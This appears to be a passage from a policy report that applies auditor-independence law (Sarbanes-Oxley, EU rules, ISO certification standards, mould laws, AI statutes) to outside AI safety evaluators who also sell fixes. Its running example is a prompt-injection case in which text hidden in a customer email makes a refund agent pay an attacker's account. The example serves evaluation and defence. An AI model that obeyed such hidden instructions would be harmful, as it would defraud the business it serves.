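The best-known omission from the list is tax advice. The Journal of Accountancy noted that the Act allowed auditors to sell it with approval from the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors that oversees the audit. Yet a tax adviser may calculate figures that appear in the accounts, so tax advice can raise nearly the same self-review problem that led to the ban on valuations. The three principles therefore don't settle every case, and Congress also had to decide how much inconvenience to impose on companies.

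Accountants worried that the bans would spread. When some states considered similar rules for private companies, Richard Kretz, an accountant in Connecticut, told the Journal of Accountancy that the result would be "a disaster", because those companies depended on their auditors for consulting. He added that such clients provided a large part of his firm's income. Even so, the owners of a small private company can judge its auditor's advice far better than thousands of outside shareholders can.

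### Committee approval and rules about people

Services that are not banned still need advance approval from the audit committee. Committee members count as independent only if they accept no consulting or advisory fees from the company and are not affiliated with it. The company must tell investors each time a non-audit service is approved. According to FindLaw, SEC rules that took effect on 6 May 2003 also require companies to disclose more about the fees they pay their auditors and the services they receive.

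The Act excuses a company from advance approval if it did not realise at the time that the services were non-audit services, they come to no more than 5% of what it pays the auditor that year, and the committee approves them before the audit ends. For Enron, the limit would have been $2.6 million. The exception is useful for honest mistakes, since the boundary between an audit question and a consulting question is often unclear.

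Whether committee approval helps depends on the directors. Enron's board approved much of its off-the-books activity, and the U.S. Senate found that no director objected to the chart showing where the $27 billion was. Under the White House accord, a similar committee at each AI company receives evaluators' reports but does not have to approve other purchases from those evaluators. A company could require that approval itself, which would matter most for services that its contract with the evaluator did not ban.

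To limit familiarity with the client, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five consecutive years. The accounting firm can stay, because Congress ordered only a study of mandatory firm rotation.

Under a cooling-off rule, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or equivalent worked on that company's audit as the firm's employee during the year before the audit began. The company can still hire the person, but the firm then loses the audit, which gives both sides a reason to avoid such a move. The rule does not cover junior jobs or auditors who are still negotiating for a job with the client.

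An AI version of the rule would need different job titles. If an evaluator's lead tester became a developer's head of safety, that developer would have to find another evaluator for the next year. The American rule would not cover METR's hiring of an Anthropic employee, because that person moved from a developer to an evaluator.

### The European list and the fee cap

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) covers audits of listed companies, banks, insurers and other "public-interest entities". Like the American Act, it bans bookkeeping, valuations, work on internal audit and certain legal services, but it is broader in three respects:

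- It bans many tax services, including tax advice, although member states may allow some of them if they have little or no effect on the accounts.
- It binds every member of the auditor's international network and also protects the audited company's parent and subsidiaries within the EU.
- It explicitly bans designing or implementing internal controls and risk management procedures related to financial information, as well as financial computer systems.

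In its rules for subsidiaries outside the EU, the EU also distinguishes between conflicts that safeguards might reduce and conflicts they cannot. If another member of the auditor's network sells one of these subsidiaries a banned service, such as a valuation, the auditor may be able to continue with suitable safeguards. But the regulation treats the conflict as one that no safeguard can fix if the network takes part in the subsidiary's decisions, keeps its books, or designs its financial controls or systems. Designing a developer's AI safeguards is the closest equivalent to designing a company's financial controls, so European lawmakers would probably have treated it the same way.

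Services that remain legal are subject to a fee cap. Once an auditor has sold them to a client for three consecutive years, its annual fees for them may not exceed 70% of the client's average audit fee over the past three years. If Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for each of three annual audits, the cap would have been $17.5 million, below the $27 million it paid Andersen for consulting in 2000.

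The cap still allows a lot of consulting. If the audit fee stays steady, other services can make up about 41% of what the client pays the auditor. Under the regulation's wording, an auditor may also be able to avoid the cap by selling no such services every third or fourth year. The cap also rises with the audit fee, so an auditor and a client who wanted more consulting could raise that fee.

A fee cap would be a poor substitute for a ban in AI evaluation. In the refund case, a full evaluation costs $300,000, so a 70% cap would allow $210,000 of other sales. This would rule out the $900,000 filter, but the evaluator could still sell a $200,000 filter and then test it. A cap reduces the self-interest threat from a large sale but does little about self-review, which depends on who did the work.

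EU rules also limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. If a client provides more than 15% of the auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee must consider having another auditor review the work before the audit report comes out. If the share stays above 15%, the auditor can continue for at most two more years, and only if the committee agrees.

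Few specialised AI evaluators could pass this test. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the White House accord would get 16.7% of its fees from each, and would need a seventh client of the same size to fall below 15%. The test is still useful for deciding when an evaluation needs a second reviewer. A strict limit would favour big consulting firms, which have many clients but may also sell many more services.

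### What fee studies can and cannot show

Researchers have studied whether auditors who earn more from other services do worse audits. They can rarely observe an auditor's judgment, so they have to rely on some visible sign of a bad audit, and three well-known American studies used different signs.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined *earnings management*, in which managers use accounting choices to make profits look the way they want. Researchers typically estimate what a company's accounting adjustments should have been and treat unusual departures from that estimate as suspicious. The method can cover many companies, but it can wrongly flag a company whose business is just unusual.

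DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied *going-concern opinions*, which are auditors' public warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. Clients hate these warnings, so they are a direct test of whether an auditor will deliver bad news. But the warnings mainly concern companies in financial trouble, so an auditor who gave in to a prosperous client on a doubtful profit figure would not show up in the data.

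Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used *restatements*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement is good evidence that the original accounts were wrong, but undiscovered errors are not restated.

Studies that use such different signs can disagree even if all of them are sound. For example, consulting might make an auditor lenient about a profit estimate but not about a looming bankruptcy. The type of service matters too. An auditor who gives tax advice might learn something that improves the audit, while one who installs an accounting system might become reluctant to criticise it. A study that combines fees for both services could find no effect because the two influences cancel out.

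The answer also depends on how researchers measure fees. A small company that pays $100,000 for its audit and $108,000 for consulting has the same fee ratio as Enron in 2000. But losing the small company would hardly matter to a large accounting firm, whereas Enron was Andersen's second-largest American client.

A deeper problem with fee data is that companies choose how much consulting to buy. A company that is expanding fast or replacing its systems may need more advice and make more accounting mistakes, even if its auditor is honest. Baghai and Becker's study of India avoided this problem by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same company. Audit researchers can't easily do the same, because most companies have only one auditor.

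Fee data also omit sales an auditor hopes to make. An auditor that sold a client no consulting this year but is bidding for a $10 million contract appears free of conflict in the data. Andersen's estimate of $100 million a year would not have appeared in any table of fees paid.

Finally, a study can easily miss a small but harmful effect. Suppose that consulting raises the share of audits that lead to a restatement from 2% to 2.5%, an increase of a quarter. A researcher would need roughly 14,000 audits with consulting and 14,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A finding of no significant effect in a few thousand audits is therefore weak evidence that consulting is harmless.

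Bias is harder to prove statistically in AI evaluation than in company audits, because there are few evaluators, no common disclosure of fees and no agreed equivalent of a financial restatement. A developer that waits for such proof before restricting the services its evaluator can sell may wait decades.

### The case for a ban without proof of bias

A conflict of interest can make an audit less useful even if it never changes the auditor's opinion. Shareholders indirectly pay for an audit so that they and others can trust the accounts. In 2003 testimony, the PCAOB said that Enron and other scandals had left the public with the impression that it could not trust company reports and that outside accountants would help executives falsify them.

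Suspicion alone can make an AI evaluator's certificate much less useful, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20% of the models sent for evaluation are unsafe, and that an honest evaluator passes every safe model and 10% of the unsafe ones. If customers know the evaluator is honest, they can conclude that a certified model has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. If they instead think there is a 30% chance that the evaluator passes everything because it wants to sell its filter, that figure rises to 8.5%. This happens even if the evaluator is honest, because customers cannot verify that. A ban that removed the suspicion would restore most of the certificate's value, which would benefit the evaluator, the developer and the customers.

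This argument needs limits, because a determined critic can find a suspicious tie almost anywhere. The informed outsider in IESBA's test of appearance would worry about an evaluator testing a filter it had designed, but probably not about an evaluator that had once sold the developer a training course on writing clear reports. A ban also has to remove enough suspicion to justify its drawbacks, and it will not reassure customers who distrust the evaluator mainly because the developer chooses and pays it. EU lawmakers recognised this problem when they listed the client-pays system among the conflicts their regulation was meant to reduce.

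The main drawback of prohibiting services is that companies have fewer suppliers to choose from. In June 2026, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said the chairman of a company and a member of its audit committee had told him that independence restrictions left them with no choice of auditor. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, quotes them as calling auditor choice "an investor protection issue". The complaint is plausible. A multinational that uses one of the four largest firms as its auditor, another to design its financial systems and a third for valuations has only one left that could take over the audit.

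A developer can run out of evaluators in the same way, and faster, because only a handful of organisations can test frontier models for scheming or loss of control. To reduce this risk, a developer should make sure, before it buys a monitoring tool from one evaluator, that at least one other qualified evaluator has no conflicting contract and could do the outside evaluation.

### Changes to the American rules

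The SEC last eased its auditor independence rules in 2020, according to NYSSCPA, the New York State accountants' society. The SEC is now reviewing them again, partly because private equity firms are buying stakes in accounting firms and partly because of AI. In December 2025, SEC Chief Accountant Hohl said his office was beginning to explore whether the rules needed updating (*SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

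Hohl then suggested that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own ethics rules, which it had adopted as a temporary measure more than two decades earlier. "They don't need their own rules," he said in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). After reports that the SEC planned to weaken independence standards, he told a conference in June that "nothing could be further from the truth".

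By July he had a three-step plan, summarised in the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The SEC's staff would update their published guidance, work with the PCAOB to align its rules with the SEC's, and possibly revisit the SEC's own rules. Hohl said that the SEC would not propose a rule before 2027. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff are preparing a proposal on auditor independence for the first quarter of 2027.

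None of this removes the eight bans in section 201, which only Congress can repeal. But the SEC and the PCAOB can change how the bans work in practice, and despite Hohl's assurances, it is not yet clear what they will propose. An AI contract signed this month should therefore list the prohibited services itself. If it only requires independence "under SEC rules", a rule change meant for accountants could alter which services it prohibits as early as next year.

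### Applying the list to AI services

No law applies these bans to AI evaluators. The table below is this report's own application of the three audit principles to five services an evaluator might sell to a developer. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Service sold to the developer | Closest banned audit service | Principle | Could the same firm evaluate the result? |
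|---|---|---|---|
| Designing safeguards, such as a filter | Designing internal controls (EU) | Own work | No, including at the retest |
| Supplying training data | Bookkeeping, but the match is loose | Own work | Not for behaviour the data was meant to shape; possibly for unrelated matters, such as network security |
| Building the monitoring system | Designing financial information systems | Own work; also management if the firm runs the system | No, and it could not assess other safety claims that depend on the monitoring |
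| Writing the safety case | Preparing financial statements; legal services | Own work and advocacy | No, for any part of the system the safety case covers |
| Running the developer's internal tests | Running internal audit | Own work; also management if the firm decides what to do about the results | No, if the outside conclusion relies on those tests |

Training data is the hardest of these to classify. If an evaluator writes 5,000 examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, it should not certify that the model refuses them. The case for prohibition is weaker if the evaluator sells a general collection of scientific papers to dozens of developers, because the collection has little connection with any one model's safety. A reasonable rule would depend on whether a bad evaluation result could reflect badly on the data, which it clearly could for the refusal examples but usually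 could not for the papers.

Designing and running its own tests is part of an outside evaluator's job, but a conflict arises when the same firm also staffs the internal team that the developer relies on to check its controls. A company that hired one firm as both the internal team and the outside auditor under the White House accord would have two layers of checking that both depend on the same firm's judgment.

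Audit law bans certain services during the audit, and a developer that copied this timing unchanged would leave a large gap. Companies need an audit every year, so the ban is in practice continuous for a firm that keeps a client. AI evaluations are often single projects. If the ban covered only a six-week test of the refund agent, the evaluator could deliver an alarming report and sell the filter the following Monday. It could also sell the filter first and start the evaluation a week after installing it. A contract for AI evaluation therefore needs to prohibit the listed services for a fixed period before and after the work as well as during it. A year on each side would roughly match the annual audit cycle.

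The other gap comes from applying the bans one client at a time. This works for accounting, because a harsh audit of one company does little to sell consulting to another. But under the American rule, Apollo could evaluate OpenAI's monitoring and sell Watcher, its own monitor, to OpenAI's customers, as long as it sold nothing on the banned list to OpenAI itself. A developer could close this gap by barring the evaluator from assessing any product that competes with the evaluator's own, even if the developer buys nothing else from the evaluator.

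## Drawing the line between a finding and advice

A contract that bars an evaluator from designing safeguards must also specify how much the evaluator may write about repairs in its report. Engineers can do little with a line that reads "the agent failed test 14". But a report that names the exact change that would stop the attack is close to a design, and the evaluator may later have to judge that design.

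Other fields have dealt with this in two ways. International standards for certifiers limit how specific an assessor's advice can be. American laws on mould in buildings let the assessor write a detailed repair plan but bar the same firm from doing the repair. The rules that apply to AI include both approaches, and several leave the question open.

### What a certifier may tell its client

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for firms that certify or inspect things. A firm has to follow them only if it wants accreditation, has agreed to them in a contract, or works under a law that requires them. ISO and IEC revise the standards every few years, so a contract should name the edition it means.

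ISO/IEC 17065 covers firms that certify products, processes and services. Its 2012 edition defines consultancy for products as taking part in their design, manufacture, installation, maintenance or distribution. A certifier may not do any of these things for a product it certifies, and it may not offer consultancy to its clients. The ban also covers the rest of the certifier's legal entity and companies it controls. The certifier may still explain its findings and clarify what the requirements mean. In the refund case, the testing firm could not certify an agent that had the firm's own filter installed, because the firm would have supplied part of the product.

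ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers firms that certify management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. The 2015 edition bans these firms from selling consultancy, which means helping to establish, implement or maintain such a system, for example by writing a client's procedures. The ban applies even to organisations the firm will never certify. The bans in American audit law, by contrast, cover only the clients a firm audits.

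The management-system standard also has the clearest test for borderline cases. It treats client-specific solutions, but not general information, as consultancy. An auditor may explain the purpose of a requirement, describe known methods and tools, share public examples of good practice, and point out where the client could improve, but may not recommend a specific solution. Trainers face the same limit.

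An evaluator can apply this test by asking whether a sentence about a remedy could appear unchanged in another client's report. "Agents that act on incoming email often need a limit on what they can do without approval" could be reused this way, but "Cap this agent's refunds at $250 and send the rest to your payments team" is specific to one client.

The rule on reporting failures is stricter. An auditor who finds that a client has broken a requirement must describe the evidence in detail, but must not suggest the cause or the solution. This makes sense for management systems, since an auditor who has named the cause has a stake in the repair. It would work badly for AI, where the cause can be part of the evidence and, for an interpretability firm such as Goodfire, may be the whole finding. Suppose the hidden instructions succeed only when the agent has also opened the customer's order history.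 That is part of the cause, but nobody could reproduce the attack without knowing it.

The test also measures how specific the advice is, not why the evaluator gave it. "Companies commonly deal with this by installing an email filter" is general, but it is also an advertisement if the evaluator sells email filters. Both standards address part of this problem by barring certifiers from marketing their work as linked to a consultancy, or from suggesting that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. A contract for an AI evaluation could also require any list of general remedies to include the ones the evaluator doesn't sell.

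Both standards also use waiting periods. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the usual minimum is two years after the certifier has carried out a client's internal audits, or after a related company or an individual auditor has advised the client. A firm that staffed a developer's internal control team under the White House accord would therefore have to wait two years before certifying that developer's management system. ISO/IEC 17065 lets the certifier or the certification scheme set the period for individual staff, and mentions two years as common.

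ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so it keeps that standard's ban on consultancy. It fits the refund case less well than the product standard does, because its certificates cover how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular agent is safe. A firm that sold the company one email filter has arguably not helped to establish or maintain a management system, although it would still have a general duty to be impartial.

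### Inspectors and defence contractors

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, accepts that some inspectors belong to companies with other business. Its 2012 edition sorts them into three types:

- *Type A* bodies are independent of everyone involved. They may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect.
- *Type B* bodies are separate units of an organisation that does such work, and they inspect only for that organisation.
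- *Type C* bodies also belong to organisations that do such work, but they may inspect for outside customers. Different people must do the two jobs on any one item, unless a regulation allows an exception.

METR, which sells no fixes, is closest to Type A. A developer's internal testing team resembles Type B, and a firm that tests an agent and sells a filter for it resembles Type C. All three types can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, so a customer should ask which type an accredited inspector is.

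The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme relies on this standard and adds a time limit. Its rule took effect in December 2024 and covers companies that handle sensitive defence information. Many of them need a certificate from an outside assessment firm, which must meet ISO/IEC 17020. A firm may assess some companies and advise others on preparing for assessment, but neither a firm nor an individual assessor may take part in certifying a company they helped prepare within the previous three years.

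A certificate also lasts three years, so an assessor that sells a client repair work soon after one assessment will usually lose the next one. This protects the next assessment well but does less to protect the finding that led to the sale. In the refund case, the firm would still gain by exaggerating the fault, selling the filter and giving up the testing, because the $600,000 profit on the filter exceeds the $400,000 that future testing is worth.

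### Mould laws

A company that both tests a house for mould and removes it is in almost the same position as the testing firm in the refund case. Texas, Florida and New York have laws that restrict this combination, but their wording differs.

| | Texas | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Assessing and removing mould on the same project | Doing one job on a structure within 12 months of doing the other | Assessing and removing mould on the same property |
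| Common ownership | Nobody may own a stake in both firms on a project | The ban reaches some companies under common control | Nobody may own a stake in both firms on a property |
| Small jobs | No removal licence needed below 25 contiguous square feet | The law covers mould of more than 10 square feet | The law covers areas of more than 10 square feet |

Each wording leaves a different gap. The parties can dispute when one "project" ends and another begins. Florida's 12-month limit is easy to check, but the firm can sell the fix once it expires. New York's "property" is the broadest of the three, since a house remains the same property as long as it stands. But an AI system changes far more often than a house, so a contract that used New York's wording would have to say whether next month's version of the agent is still the same system.

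Florida exempts some licensed building contractors from part of its ban, but it is stricter about money. It forbids referral payments between assessors and removers, as well as fees that depend on what an assessment concludes. The referral rule is worth copying because an evaluator that earns a commission on another company's filter has much the same reason to exaggerate as one that sells its own.

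In Texas and New York, the assessor also writes the repair plan, which specifies the areas that need work, the methods the removal firm should use and the results that will count as success. A different firm does the removal, and a licensed assessor then confirms that it worked. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could not give its client anything nearly as specific.

This arrangement gives the owner a usable plan and removes most of the assessor's reason to exaggerate. Some remains because nobody pays for a plan or a final check unless the assessor finds mould. In the refund case, an evaluator might earn a $25,000 profit on a repair plan and a retest, which is a much weaker reason to report a doubtful fault than $600,000 from a filter. A self-review threat also remains if the assessor who wrote the plan does the final check. Setting the criteria for success before the repair starts helps,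 because the assessor can't relax them afterwards without someone noticing.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the strictest independence rule for AI assessors, but the rule covers few of them. It applies to notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities approve to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement, and the Act specifically mentions consultancy.

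These requirements have applied since August 2025. Their effect is limited because providers can assess most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list themselves, and because the requirements don't cover evaluators of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The condition about competitors would be useful more widely. Goodfire, for example, could not easily meet it when assessing OpenAI, because Anthropic is one of Goodfire's shareholders.

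In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. As Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes, a developer that has signed the code needs an independent assessment unless its model is similar to another that has already proved safe enough, or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code calls for evaluators to have expertise and maintain security and confidentiality, but it does not list services they must give up. Tech Policy Press also warns that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A ban on selling fixes could increase that dependence by removing a source of income.

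The EU's Digital Services Act has the most useful model for an AI contract. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from their recommendation algorithms. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

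Unlike the CMMC rule, the ban in the year after the audit protects the current finding, because the auditor can't profit quickly from alarming its client. The ban covers only services related to the audited matters, so an auditor could still sell payroll training to the platform. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, but the auditor, like a mould assessor in Texas, can't be paid to carry them out.

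### American rules

The law firm Cooley (2026) compares audits under the Digital Services Act with those under a new Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had first passed a similar requirement, but according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), it was dropped after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

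The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need an audit until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its published safety framework. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the report, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

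According to DLA Piper (2026), the law also contains provisions to ensure that the auditor is independent and suitably experienced. A general duty of independence does not specify whether the auditor may also sell the developer a filter, so a developer preparing for 2028 should settle that question in the contract.

New York City has enforced a law requiring third-party audits since July 2023, although DLA Piper calls the law discussed above the only American AI law that requires one. The city's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also may not be employed by the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, at any point during the audit.

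An auditor that had helped repair a hiring tool would thus probably be permanently barred from auditing it. But the rules have the same gap as CMMC, because they let an auditor report bias and then sell the repair, as long as someone else does the next audit.

No U.S. federal law requires outside evaluation of AI models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers hire a licensed verifier to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. Each verifier would have to certify that it had no conflicts of interest, but the draft leaves the definition of a conflict to later regulations. Those regulations would also require verifiers to report their sources of funding and revenue. The section on verifiers does not expressly ban them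 from selling fixes.

Obernolte and Trahan followed it with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July and it went to two House committees. The bill has separate rules for two kinds of assessor. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

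Owning shares in the developer would clearly count as a "financial interest", but it is debatable whether a contract to supply a filter would. The bill expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit, which suggests that its drafters did not mean the term to cover ordinary commercial payments. An auditor that wanted to sell a filter could argue that the contract was just another payment for services.

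The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to have a licensed verifier, and it again leaves conflicts of interest to regulations. The verifier's report must recommend any corrective actions the developer needs to take. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether that response is adequate. This creates a mild self-review threat even if the verifier sells nothing, because the verifier first gives advice and then judges how well the developer has followed it.

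The bill could also encourage verifiers to recommend too much. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. Each extra recommendation would therefore help protect the verifier's licence, while the developer would bear the cost. The government could check for both problems by ordering a further assessment to validate the findings or examine the repairs, and the bill does not require the original verifier to do it.

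The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that GAO, Congress's auditing arm, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. It also says that the July version of the bill would have overridden related state laws, and names those of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither the revision nor the two rival bills before Congress would override stronger state laws. Illinois's audit requirement would therefore probably survive, but the independence clauses of the July text may still change.

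| Rule | Status | Does it bar selling fixes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | In force | Yes, if the consultancy could conflict with the assessment |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yes, for related services, for 12 months before and after the audit |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Not after an audit, but an auditor that helps develop the tool can't audit it again |
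| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Requires independence; the contract should settle sales of fixes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | No express ban; bars mutual financial interests for auditors and requires disclosure of conflicts |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No express ban; leaves conflicts and funding disclosure to regulations |

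### One finding written three ways

The testers of the refund agent could report its main weakness in three ways. They could describe only the fault:

> Text hidden in a customer's email made the agent send a refund to an account we controlled in 38 of 200 attempts. The largest refund was $4,200. The agent had opened the customer's order history in all 200 attempts. In another 100 attempts without the order history, no attack worked. We attach the emails and logs.

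They could add general remedies:

> Developers commonly reduce this kind of risk by limiting what an agent can do without approval, keeping outside text separate from instructions, screening incoming messages, or retraining the model. We have not compared these options for your system.

Or they could follow the description of the fault with a tailored design:

> Cap unapproved refunds at $250 and send larger ones to your payments team. Strip invisible text at the mail gateway, and block any message that scores above 0.7 on a classifier for hidden instructions. Do not let the agent open the order history until the message has passed both checks.

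Most of these rules do not apply to a private test of a refund agent, so the table shows how each rule would treat the reports if it applied.

| Rule | Fault alone | With general remedies | With a tailored design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1 | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| CMMC | Allowed | Probably allowed | Counts as consulting, which would bar the firm from certifying the client for three years |
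| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed, as consultancy |
| Digital Services Act | Not enough if the opinion is not positive | Probably too vague | Allowed in the report, but the auditor can't sell the work |
| Texas and New York mould laws | Not enough for a repair to start | Not enough for a repair to start | Required, but another firm must do the repair |
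| FRONTIER Act, July text, licensed verifiers | Not enough if the developer needs to act | May be too vague | Allowed; regulations would decide on sales |

All of these rules let the evaluator describe the fault in full. They differ on the tailored design because they are meant to prevent different problems. The ISO standards are meant to keep an assessor from judging its own ideas at the next assessment. The mould laws and the Digital Services Act mainly protect the client from an assessor who would profit from the repair. A firm that sells a filter and then retests it raises both concerns, so a contract that copies only one approach will leave one of them unaddressed.

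For a private debugging job, the tailored design is probably the best value, since the company's engineers can judge it and somebody else can build it. If customers will rely on the retest, the evaluator should stop at general remedies or leave the retest to another firm. Testers who list general remedies start giving advice once they write that a cap would be the best of the four options for this company, even though they have designed nothing.

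An evaluator can also supply a tailored design without writing one. If the company's engineer asks whether the agent would pass with a $500 cap on refunds, then $300, then $250, and the evaluator answers each time, the evaluator ends up choosing the cap. Bond arrangers and rating analysts worked out the size of AAA slices in much the same way. The evaluator can avoid this by explaining the pass criteria once, in writing, and then testing only changes that the company has already built. It should also record every question and answer of this kind, so that whoever reviews the retest can see how much of the repair came from the evaluator.

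## Choosing between a ban, separate companies and internal barriers

A contract can limit what testers write about repairs, but their employer may still make money from those repairs. How much this affects the testers depends on how closely the firm's evaluation and repair businesses are connected. The table lists the main options, from strictest to loosest.

| Structure | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
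|---|---|---|---|
| The firm only evaluates | All profit from fixes | Dependence on developers for fees and access; staff who hope for jobs at companies that sell fixes | Lost income, which may leave the firm more dependent on a few clients |
| The firm never does both jobs for the same client | Selling a fix to an alarmed client; retesting its own fix | Published findings can still advertise the fix to other buyers | The client needs two suppliers, and both need access to its systems |
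| Separate companies under one owner | Day-to-day control of testers by the people who sell fixes | One owner profits from both; often a shared brand and staff transfers | Two boards and management teams, plus someone to monitor the owner |
| Separate units with internal barriers | Sales staff seeing results early or managing testers | Shared profits, brand, senior managers and careers | Compliance staff, and less sharing of technical knowledge |
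| Disclosure alone | Hidden conflicts | Every incentive | Little for the firm, but readers must work out how far to discount its findings |

The ranking depends on each rule covering the whole corporate group. If a ban on selling fixes to evaluation clients binds only one legal entity, a sister company can sell them instead, which leaves the evaluator and the seller as separate companies under one owner. EU audit law closes this gap by binding every member of an auditor's network.

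### How much the testers care about the profit

The earlier formula for a doubtful finding, qR − dF, treats the firm as one person. Separation is meant to make the testers care less about R, the profit on the fix. A weight, s, can represent this:

testers' gain from reporting = s × qR − dF

If the testers care about filter profits as much as testing income, s is 1. If they don't care about filter profits at all, s is 0. The invented figures for the refund agent then give these results:

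| s | Reporting hidden instructions | Reporting miscalculated refunds | Reporting at the retest that the filter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | −$260,000 | −$380,000 |
| 0.5 | $0 | −$290,000 | −$230,000 |
| 0 | −$120,000 | −$320,000 | −$80,000 |

Separation helps most at the retest, where it removes $300,000 of the $380,000 penalty for reporting honestly. In the first round of testing, complete separation has the same effect as giving up the filter business. The testers no longer gain by exaggerating problems, but they still have a reason to keep quiet about them.

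Nobody can measure s directly, but an outsider can look for things that raise it, such as bonuses tied to group profits, shares in the parent company, a chief executive who runs both businesses, and a career path that usually leads from testing into the product team. Internal barriers often restrict the flow of information, for example by hiding test results from sales staff until the report is final. That is useful, but it does little to lower s if every tester owns shares whose value depends on filter sales.

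### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested products for more than 130 years and has changed both its source of income and its corporate structure. It grew out of the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, where William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected unproven electrical installations. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. Merrill stayed in Chicago, opened a laboratory in a fire insurance patrol station with $350 of equipment, and signed its first test report in March 1894.

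His first money came from two insurance bodies, the Chicago Fire Underwriters' Association and the Western Insurance Union. Insurers lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building, so they had good reason to want accurate tests, and they sold no wiring themselves. They might even have preferred tests that were too strict, since manufacturers would pay for the extra safety.

UL now earns its income from the companies whose products it tests. This gave it access to much more money than two insurance associations could provide, but also introduced the client-pays problem.

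UL used a label to address another problem, that the goods a factory ships can differ from the sample that was tested. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill was apparently struck by how easily companies could sell bogus fire-protection products, and set up the label service in 1906 so that buyers could recognise the ones that worked. The company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* dates the first label, for a fire extinguisher, to 1905, and adds that Merrill began regular inspections at the manufacturer's plant to check that the extinguisher still met the requirements.

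The system soon covered many other products. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 91.00* (2012) reprints an early account from inside UL, describing inspectors who visited about 1,000 factories in some 100 industries, daily or as often as necessary. They examined and tested the output, and a product got a label only if it matched the sample UL had approved. In some industries, UL also followed up on labelled goods after they left the factory.

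Certifiers of fire extinguishers test the product and also visit the factory. An AI evaluator would similarly need to keep checking an agent after it passes, because the developer can change its model or instructions the next day.

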